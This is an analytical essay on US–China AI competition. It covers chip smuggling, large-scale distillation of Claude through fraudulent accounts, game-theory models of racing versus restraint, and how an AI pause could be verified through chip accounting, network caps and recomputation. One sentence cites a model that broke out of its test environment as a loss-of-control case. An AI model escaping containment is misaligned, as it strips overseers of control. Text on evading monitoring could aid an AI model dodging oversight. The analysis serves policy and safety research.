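Anthropic argues that Chinese AI labs are getting help, mostly from the United States. Some of that help is smuggled hardware. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, US officials also say that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

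Amodei never expected the controls to stop all of this. He told ChinaTalk that a company could probably acquire tens of thousands of chips illegally, but that a million would cost close to $100 billion and be much harder to hide. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 25,000 chips. The controls may therefore limit the largest training runs even if many chips are smuggled past them.

Offshore data centres are a bigger gap, because American law restricts the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. In early 2025 Amodei was less worried about this than about chip exports, because Washington could cut off remote access at once, whereas a chip in China can train one model after another. By May 2026 Anthropic was listing foreign data centres among the loopholes to close.

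Washington might also choose to sell the chips. President Trump has approved exports of Nvidia's H200, though Beijing had not yet cleared it for import in mid-2026, according to Egypt Independent. A House committee says the US government approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Those chips may not all have been delivered, but the number is far larger than in any of the smuggling cases. The second premise therefore depends on a policy that the US government is not clearly following.

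Distillation gives Chinese developers abilities rather than hardware. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, describes how they can train directly on an American model's answers, copy the reasoning that leads to them, or have the American model clean their data and grade their own model's work. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models by three Chinese companies. One researcher estimated that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. Split evenly, each company's share would be about 8 to 21 times the whole set of worked examples that DeepSeek used to refine its R1 model.

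These companies are hard to stop. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Another time, one of the companies switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Many customers also reach American models through cloud providers that promise not to share their data, so the developer may never see suspicious patterns of use.

No one knows how much distillation helps. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need inputs that outsiders cannot get. CNAS considers the circumstantial evidence strong enough to act on, since skilled companies are unlikely to spend so much effort on something useless. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many months the lead would grow if the copying stopped.

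Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. CNAS agrees that much distillation is legitimate but objects to fake accounts and evasion of access rules. The dispute is therefore mostly about who may distill whose models.

### How would months become safety?

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it for safety work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. A year earlier, he gave ChinaTalk the example of a country that is two years ahead, uses six months to make its systems safe, and keeps the rest of its lead.

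Amodei's June essay describes a system in which qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

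Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead of China and a new model fails its test for loss of control. The government halts development for nine months while researchers find the fault, repair it and test again. China carries on at its usual pace, so the United States is still nine months ahead when its work resumes.

If the estimate was wrong and the true lead was six months, the same decision would let China draw level in the sixth month and move three months ahead by the ninth.

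| True lead at the start | Length of the halt | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 months | United States 18 months ahead |
| 18 months | 9 months | United States 9 months ahead |
| 6 months | 9 months | China 3 months ahead |
| 6 months | 3 months | United States 3 months ahead |

A cautious government with a six-month lead could halt development for perhaps three months. It would also have to allow for error, because current estimates of the lead differ by several months.

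The arithmetic leaves out two factors. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, as Kokotajlo argues, the lead will last longer than the table indicates. Automated AI research could shorten the lead. The United States would lose much more progress in a month's halt if AI systems were doing the research, and China might reach the same acceleration while American laboratories waited.

Much also depends on whether the government delays the release of models or their development. If a company withholds a finished model from the public but keeps training its successor, its lead over China doesn't shrink, and outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use. Delaying release works well against hackers and terrorists, but it does little about loss of control, which can happen inside the laboratory, as it did when OpenAI's model broke out of its test environment. To guard against that, the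 company would have to stop building for a while, which would reduce its lead. Amodei's proposal includes tests for loss of control, but the power it would give the government is mainly over release.

### The coalition of democracies

Amodei doesn't expect the United States to hold the lead alone, and his June essay proposes a global coalition that starts with democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules so that a company faced similar tests everywhere, and they would help defend one another against hostile uses of AI. They would also share the economic gains, for example by approving AI-designed medicines together.

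The main condition for joining would be that countries reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against abuse by their own governments. Amodei's suggestions for the United States include banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and requiring legal oversight of those the military uses abroad. Each country would otherwise keep full authority over its own affairs.

The coalition would then grow by making membership attractive and exclusion a disadvantage. Less democratic countries could join once they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. Amodei leaves open who would decide whether a country had met them. That could be a serious problem because the United States would supply most of the benefits, so other members might hesitate to rule that it had failed to meet the standards. Current Affairs, an American magazine, accuses him of dividing the world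 into good democracies and bad autocracies while the US government itself is behaving dangerously.

For China, the terms come close to demanding that the Communist Party give up a central method of rule. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* put the idea more bluntly. As quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, it called for "robust military superiority (the stick)" and a share of AI's benefits as the carrot for countries that supported promoting democracy. The 2026 version emphasises mutual defence and sovereignty, but it still aims to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that refuse.

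### Would the leader slow down?

The record so far is mixed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026 because of the harm it could do to computer security. In July, The Washington Post reported that US officials had delayed the release of the latest American models for several weeks because they feared hackers would get them. Both cases show that caution is possible even when China is only months behind, but they were only short delays in release.

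A wide lead has not reliably produced caution. At some point since 2023 the lead was 14 months, within Anthropic's target range, but no American law used it to slow development. Amodei recalls that most policymakers and companies at the time saw little reason to depart from a laissez-faire approach. This is weak evidence about the future, since AI was much less alarming then, but it suggests that fear of the technology matters at least as much as the size of the lead.

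The hopeful scenario in Anthropic's paper isn't very cautious. It has the United States 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, with the lead still growing and American companies releasing models dramatically better than their previous ones. The lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms, but the paper doesn't say how much of it anyone should use to develop AI more slowly.

Competition between a country's own companies can also use up its lead over China. An American company that stops for nine months loses to another American company long before it loses to a Chinese one. Amodei replies that domestic rivals are subject to the same laws, so if Congress requires every company to pass the same tests, none gains by skipping them. He sees no comparable authority over Washington and Beijing, and this is his main reason for treating domestic and international competition differently.

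The reply is sound in principle, but it works only if such a law exists. The state laws that Anthropic helped to pass in California, New York and Illinois require companies to disclose their safety procedures, not to slow down. In January Amodei admitted that Washington had largely rejected even chip controls and the modest regulation he wanted, because there was so much money to be made. Supporters of the lead-first strategy therefore have to win two political fights, one against selling chips to China and one against companies that want to use the lead for growth.

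Ordinary safety rules might not require a large lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that meeting safety advocates' concrete demands would reduce the United States' advantage by perhaps 1 or 2%. If so, fear of China is a poor reason to refuse mandatory testing now. A lead of 12 to 24 months matters for a more ambitious measure, halting development for many months after a test goes badly wrong.

### Could the pursuit of dominance provoke a race, or a war?

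Katzke and Futerman make the best-developed case against the strategy in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. Supporters of a race tend to make the same assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

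If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have to regard an American project as a threat to its existence. It might try to steal the technology, which would end the American lead if it succeeded. If American security prevented theft, China would have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think it might try a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, by cyberattack or with conventional weapons, and hope that Washington would not risk nuclear war in response.

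They see three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, though its size makes that unlikely. Or China might believe it could still win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety. The third is the most awkward for Anthropic, because its strategy is meant to convince Beijing that China has fallen too far behind.

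*The Manhattan Trap* argues against a crash project to build superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from keeping a general technological advantage. Anthropic's position is somewhere in between. Its May paper describes a contest with no finish line, but in June Amodei wrote that a nation three years ahead of another in AI could be like World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anthropic wanted a lead of only two years, but that would not reassure a Chinese general who read his comparison.

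Race rhetoric might itself do damage. Ó hÉigeartaigh called his 2026 chapter on the subject *The most dangerous fiction*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Tegmark calls the "entente" of democracies fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. American talk of permanent superiority gives Chinese leaders a reason to pursue superintelligence if they are not already committed to it.

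Supporters of a democratic lead reply that the competition already exists. Anthropic points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese military intends to use AI to overtake the American military. Amodei told ChinaTalk that both countries would race by default, whatever anyone said. He also noted that a country can stay ahead either by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Export controls hold the rival back, so in principle they can widen the gap without making American companies more reckless.

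This argument answers the objection about speed better than the objection about provocation, since a country that cannot buy chips may feel as threatened as one that is falling behind in a race. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but Katzke and Futerman worry about the period before that, when an attack could still prevent the advantage. It is mildly encouraging that China has been behind since at least 2023 and has not attacked, but it has not yet had to decide whether to let a rival become unbeatable.

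### Would winning help if the winner could not control the system?

A lead determines who builds a dangerous system first but has no direct effect on whether people can control it. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the chance of losing control, but they argue that it must be higher in a world where a race is attractive. For the winner to gain a decisive advantage, its AI would have to improve very quickly, or rivals would keep up. That speed would also leave researchers the least time to check whether their safety methods still work, so each month of lead would add the least safety under the conditions that made a lead most valuable.

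They also show why a government might go ahead anyway. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, sees a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. It will then build superintelligence despite the risk to humanity. But if an agreement could bring the chance of China building it below 10%, the same government should prefer restraint.

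Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will. They illustrate this with payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. The numbers depend on the assumption that winning the race is worth little. A government that was confident of controlling its own superintelligence would value racing alone much more highly, and would again have an incentive to cheat.

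Amodei accepts that the danger is real. He has written that careful development is in "genuine tension" with the need to stay ahead, and that future systems may call for much stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear materials than those for aircraft. But he thinks there is a good chance that research on steering AI will succeed in time. His strategy depends on this because the lead is temporary. In a footnote to his January essay, he says that chip controls can delay China by no more than a few years, after which it will make its own chips. If the research takes ten years, a two-year lead will run out long before the work is done.

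Even if developers could control advanced AI, there would still be the problem of who gives it orders. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to overpower foreign armies would also let the few people in charge of it overpower their own country. A race would increase this risk because the project would have to move quickly and in secret. Amodei shares the fear and lists democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, among the possible abusers. He wants courts or independent reviewers to be able to switch off autonomous weapons. A comfortable lead would give legislators more time to write such rules, but they would have to write them before the system existed, while its builders still needed their permission.

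## When is it rational to sign an agreement that the other side might break?

Tegmark calls the competition between the United States and China a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to both companies and countries. Katzke and Futerman call the competition a trust dilemma, better known as a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government would break an unenforced agreement even if it was sure the other would keep it, whereas in a stag hunt, each would keep the agreement if it had that assurance.

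### The two games

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does. Both therefore betray, although both would serve less time if they both stayed silent.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, which is the best result for each. Either can catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag without his partner goes hungry. So a hunter stays for the stag only if he trusts his partner to stay too. The outcome is stable if both hunt the stag or both hunt rabbits, because neither hunter would gain by changing his choice alone.

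To apply this to AI, suppose for illustration that each government values winning the race at 100, losing it to its rival at 20, mutual restraint at 70 and a catastrophe at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a race with no risk of catastrophe would be worth 60 to each.

A low risk of catastrophe, say 10% if one country races alone and 20% if both race, reduces the expected payoffs. A country that races alone gets 90% of 100, or 90, and its restrained rival gets 90% of 20, or 18. If both race, each gets 80% of 60, or 48.

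| Low risk: payoff to one country | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 70 | 18 |
| It races | 90 | 48 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 90 instead of 70, and if the rival races, it yields 48 instead of 18. Both countries therefore race and get 48 each, when they would have gotten 70 each if both had held back.

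With a higher risk, 50% for racing alone and 60% for a joint race, the same values produce a stag hunt.

| High risk: payoff to one country | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 70 | 10 |
| It races | 50 | 24 |

If its rival holds back, a country now does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 70 instead of 50. But if the rival races, racing is better, with a payoff of 24 instead of 10, so mutual racing is also stable. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if a government thinks its rival is at least 41% likely to hold back. Inspections would then serve mainly to reassure each government that the other was complying, since neither would want to cheat if the other was holding back.

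### How dangerous must racing be?

In this example, mutual restraint becomes stable once racing alone carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, because a 70% chance of a payoff of 100 is worth no more than a certain payoff of 70. The value of losing to the rival doesn't affect that threshold. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same conclusion with a similar model. Fear of a rival's victory cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though it does mean that restraint requires more trust. If losing were as bad as catastrophe, each government in the high-risk case would need to be 50% confident, rather than 41%, that its rival would hold back.

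The severity of a catastrophe matters as much as its probability. If catastrophe were worth −200 instead of 0, a 10% risk would be enough to make restraint stable. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and argues that by the AI companies' own estimates a deal with China should be possible in principle. One commenter cautioned that a leader who hoped superintelligence would save him from dying of old age might value building it quickly far more than it is worth in the model.

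Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact condition. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people in most or all economic and military thinking. Let *A* be the value of getting there first and *B* the value of coming second. Let *x* be the chance that a cautious country still wins against an accelerating one, and *c* the expected cost to both countries if either accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

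(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and a cautious country still has a 30% chance of winning against a rival that accelerates. A country then gains 16 by accelerating while its rival does not. If the expected loss from doing so is above 16, the race becomes a coordination game with the same two stable outcomes as a stag hunt, in which either both countries hold back or both accelerate.

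In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, with a payoff of 5 for mutual restraint and 3 for racing alone. Like Katzke and Futerman, they assume that even the winner would face substantial risks. Both conclusions depend on an estimate of the danger that the mathematics cannot provide.

The two countries are also equals in the tables. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one to be ahead. They treat a pause as slower and safer development, after which one country still wins, and they assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the winner takes everything and the stronger country usually wins, their formulas imply that two evenly matched countries can sustain a mutual pause when losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

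If one country is so far ahead that it would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice, the trailing country joins a pause only when the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 3.6 times the value of victory. Below that level it has little reason to join, since it expects to lose after the pause. If both countries put the harm between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of victory, the leader pauses even though the trailing country races.

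Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the danger is low, they race. When it is moderate, either racing or restraint can be stable. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader stops to let safety research or its rival catch up. A company can then risk pausing alone because its rival also wants to avoid disaster. In the high-risk table above, mutual racing would become unstable if a joint race carried more than about an 83% chance of catastrophe.

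Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They add that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built, because a longer delay before a model becomes public lets a company that cheats build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

### Why do competitors cut corners?

So far each competitor has had only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets competing teams choose how much safety to give up. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI works properly instead of causing a disaster. Teams also differ in enmity, which measures how much they mind a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

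When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 means 40%. This supports the lead-first camp's claim that a wide lead leaves room for caution. But halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, which also gives the agreement-first camp a reason to improve relations.

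The formulas give the following chances of disaster if each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Competitors | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Teams are safest when they can't tell whether they are ahead, because they then don't know whether a gamble would help. Governments can't choose this ignorance, since they already have some idea of their own abilities. The more practical question is whether rivals should be open with each other.

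In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extend the earlier model by letting luck influence who wins. They find that openness usually makes the race safer. Countries compete less if they discover they are far apart, but sacrifice safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. Openness makes the race more dangerous overall only when a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

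They illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles to its own 40. In the space race, by contrast, openness made the United States hurry. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States launched its own satellite within four months. These cases show how the mechanism might work, but they are too few and too varied to test the model.

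Inspections under an AI agreement would let each country see roughly how close the other was. This knowledge should reduce the danger if one country is well ahead or if success depends heavily on luck. But if the two were nearly level and the agreement collapsed, it could make the resulting race more reckless, especially if automated AI research made a small lead decisive.

A wide lead doesn't always make the trailing country more cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a wider gap reduces the danger between mildly hostile rivals but increases it between very hostile ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also models such races and finds that when hostility is moderate, a trailing country won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

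### What do these models leave out?

Most of the models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, but the United States has several leading AI companies, each with its own reasons to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the rise from 50% to 80% between two and five teams suggests how much the number of companies could matter. Each country's domestic politics is also a game within the international one. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president, who faces an election every four years, may prefer a short-term advantage to a policy that is better for the country over decades.

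Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same risks. Suppose Beijing accepts the low-risk table and Washington accepts the high-risk one. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, it will race too, because it prefers a payoff of 24 to one of 10. Yet by its own estimates, each government would be better off if both held back than if both raced. Convincing one government of the danger is therefore not enough to prevent a race, and a government may also misread what its rival believes.

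Governments can also misjudge their rivals' progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that American fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

Many of the models end when one side wins. In reality, the loser might keep developing AI and cause a catastrophe of its own, which would make the race more dangerous. It might also gain by copying the winner cheaply, which would make winning less valuable.

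### How likely must detection be?

When cheating is tempting, an agreement has to make it a bad bet. Treat compliance as worth 0. Let *G* be the gain from cheating undetected, *L* the loss if the other side catches the cheat, and *d* the probability that it does. Cheating is then worth (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL* on average. Compliance pays when this is zero or less, which means

*d* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*).

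If *G* is 10 and *L* is 30, a 25% chance of detection is enough. If *G* rises to 90, the threshold is 75%.

This assumes every detection comes in time. Late detection does not deter cheating, because the cheater has already gained by then. If only half of detections come in time, the required probability of detection doubles.

| Gain from cheating | Loss if caught | Detection needed | Detection needed if half comes too late |
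|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% | 50% |
| 90 | 30 | 75% | 150%, which is impossible |

The condition separates three judgments that people in this debate often treat as one. The value of *d* depends on how well inspectors can verify compliance. The value of *G* depends on the other government's intentions, since a government set on dominance has more to gain from cheating than one that mainly wants security. Timeliness depends on the response window, the time between detecting a breach and the point when a response would come too late. Someone could trust inspectors to find almost every covert project, meaning AI development hidden in breach of the agreement, and still reject the agreement because they think the discoveries would come too late.

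Belief in the danger also lowers *G*, so a government that fears the technology needs less monitoring. In the low-risk table, a country that cheats on a restrained rival gains 20. If the only penalty is a return to joint racing, it loses 22 when caught, so deterrence requires a 48% chance of timely detection. If the risks are 20% for racing alone and 30% for a joint race, the gain falls to 10, the loss rises to 28, and the required chance of detection falls to 26%. In the high-risk table, cheating on a restrained rival brings no gain.

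An agreement can deter cheating even if most attempts to cheat would succeed. At a 25% threshold, three out of four would. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in more detail and calculates a threshold of about 32%, at which 68% of secret attempts would still succeed. That might be acceptable if both governments calculate carefully, but it would be a poor safeguard against a leader who underestimated the chance of detection or enjoyed taking risks.

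Governments could also try to increase *L*. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries in return for the trailing country's restraint, so a country caught cheating would lose access to them. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake.

The threat of renewed racing also becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues show that two countries can sustain restraint over many rounds if each expects the other to respond to cheating by accelerating permanently. This works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. Once AGI seems close, a country that cheats might build it before its rival's acceleration has any effect.

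### When is inspection itself a threat?

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it is often impossible to meet the deterrence condition by inspecting more to raise *d*, because inspectors learn more than whether a country is complying. They may also discover weaknesses in its defences, find targets or recruit spies.

A workable agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than that, there will be no deal, even though both countries would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off, a deal would always be possible in their model, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would reveal a breach at once, so neither country would be in a worse military position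 than if it had never signed.

Their clearest case is Iraq. The government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have put his life at risk. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons to hide, which contributed to the 2003 war.

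Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so rivals could count battleships by spying, without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had dwindled.

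The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that better-designed inspections can reduce the risk to each side's secrets. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not safely accept them itself. Later it proposed close inspection of a single Soviet production site, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides came to see the remaining risk to their secrets as small.

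Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes their explanation important but doesn't prove that the trade-off caused all of those failures. They reject explanations that treat domestic politics as the main cause, arguing that hawks object mainly because inspection really is risky. A more hopeful reading of the history, from the American security publication War on the Rocks, is that countries have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones.

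A large AI data centre is hard to hide, like a battleship, but it can serve both civilian and military purposes, like an aircraft factory. The same chips can serve hospitals, weapons designers or a banned training run. States want to restrict a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones, a dilemma Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*. Counting data centres would reveal little that a rival could exploit, but checking what runs inside them could expose military work and trade secrets. The on-site inspections in MIRI's draft would involve a severe trade-off between verification and secrecy.

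Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a country and report only whether it was complying. Each government would then have to trust that the monitor was competent, impartial and able to keep everything else it saw secret from the other side.

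## Could cheating be detected?

An agreement can deter cheating only if inspectors have a high enough chance of catching it in time. They would have to find out how many advanced chips exist, where the chips are, what they are computing, and what AI researchers are working on. These tasks get harder in roughly that order, because advanced chips are expensive and made in only a few factories, while a research idea can fit on a page.

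### How many chips exist?

Verification would start with chipmakers because large amounts of compute are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that governments force the leading producers to hand over detailed production and sales records. Inspectors would compare the total number of chips with what each country had declared, then look for any that were unaccounted for.

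New chips would be easier to monitor because auditors from both countries could watch the few factories that make them, as Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten. Ordinary electronics would matter little because training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, according to a Plan A estimate cited in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

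Chips sold before the agreement are harder to count. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of them. Most are in giant data centres, and customer records from companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC would lead investigators to many of the rest. But these records contain little information about chips that smugglers have resold, and CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* finds that existing laws make it difficult to collect detailed data on them.

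Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that smuggling could ruin a deal even if both governments wanted one. China might not know where all its chips were, so it could not prove that none were in a secret project. He argued that, for an agreement, it matters more that Beijing can find China's chips than that Washington can, so he would either enforce export controls properly or repeal them.

Smuggling is therefore good evidence that today's records are incomplete, but weaker evidence about what an agreement could achieve. The Chinese government now has little reason to help American officials trace smuggled chips. Under an agreement it would have to account for them, but if it meant to cheat, it could blame smugglers for chips it had hidden.

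### Where are the chips?

The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant can supply, which makes them hard to hide from satellites and from anyone monitoring the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee. At both, the images contradicted some of what companies had announced, so satellites can help check declarations as well as find undeclared sites.

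They are less useful for measuring what is inside a data centre. Epoch AI, which estimates the size of data centres partly from their cooling equipment, warns that the true cooling capacity can be twice or half its estimate. It also thinks that many sites below 100 megawatts could escape notice and together hold a significant amount of compute.

Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and count the chips. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies. The 98.5% figure above measures something slightly different, the share of existing chips that investigators could trace. Both figures leave between 1 and 2% that a government might be able to hide.

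How much that matters depends on the agreement. Suppose the world has ten million H100-class chips and one country hides 1.5% of them, or 150,000. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft, so 150,000 working together could reach it in about two hours. The country could soon train models far larger than a halt would allow.

Under Plan A, the same hidden chips would compete with monitored projects that had vastly more compute and were still advancing. Kokotajlo considers this an advantage over a full shutdown, because governments could adjust the speed of the monitored projects to stay ahead of any covert one. He added that the monitored projects could not go as fast as they liked, because the covert project would probably be stealing from them. Hidden chips therefore have to be detected more reliably under a halt than under Plan A.

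### What are the chips computing?

The crudest check needs no technology. Kokotajlo suggests that inspectors could visit every data centre and touch the chips to confirm that they were cold and switched off. This would enforce a complete pause, but it would also prevent companies from using the chips to serve customers. MIRI's draft and Plan A would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one.

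One way is to limit the network. When thousands of chips train a model together, each cabinet, or rack, has to send the others large updates to the model's weights. A rack that only answers users' questions sends and receives much less. Plan A would remove the fast network between racks and cap the speed of the slower one. At 10 megabytes per second, an update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send, while ordinary training may need an update every few seconds.

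Such a cap reveals almost nothing about a company's work. It becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train with less communication, though there is little evidence yet of how well those methods work for the largest models.

Recomputation is more precise, and works in four steps:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that enters and leaves the racks.
2. Inspectors pick some of the recorded tasks at random.
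3. A separate, guarded computer runs the declared program again on the same inputs.
4. If the results differ, the owner has to explain why.

A small sample is enough to catch a large violation. Suppose inspectors recheck one task in a thousand. A company that sneaks in a single false task will almost certainly go undetected. If it sneaks in 1,000, its chance of going undetected is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and with 5,000 it is below 1%. As long as each task is small, a frontier training run would need far more than 5,000.

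The taps look affordable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5% and would probably have to record only a random sample.

Recomputation shows that the declared program ran, but someone still has to decide whether it was allowed. Plan A would solve this with a list of approved models and code for running them. That should work well while new training is banned. Once training resumes, inspectors would have to judge unfamiliar programs, and a company could disguise a forbidden method as a permitted one.

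### Can inspectors check a workload without learning secrets?

Recomputation also requires someone to supply the guarded computer. If the inspectors supply it, they can see exactly what it runs, but it might leak the owner's secrets. The secrets are safer if the owner supplies it, but then the inspectors cannot be sure what it is doing.

Shielding and strict limits on outgoing data can reduce leaks, but they can protect models much better than ideas. At one kilobit per second, stealing a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years. A description of a new training method might be only 3,000 characters long, and would leak in 24 seconds at the same rate.

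*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes a system in which no confidential data would leave the building, even in encrypted form. In principle, engineers could assemble it from off-the-shelf parts and fit it to existing data centres, but it depends on guards and inspections to ensure that the devices are wired correctly. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* finds that component cost is not the obstacle to preventing leaks, though inspectors would have to check enclosures and jammers for tampering.

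Cryptography might eventually provide both secrecy and certainty, as Lawfare suggests. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could show that an approved model had produced a given output without revealing the model. In one small test, producing the proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation. That may be tolerable if inspectors demand proofs for only a tiny random sample. However, some earlier proof systems had errors that let people prove false statements.

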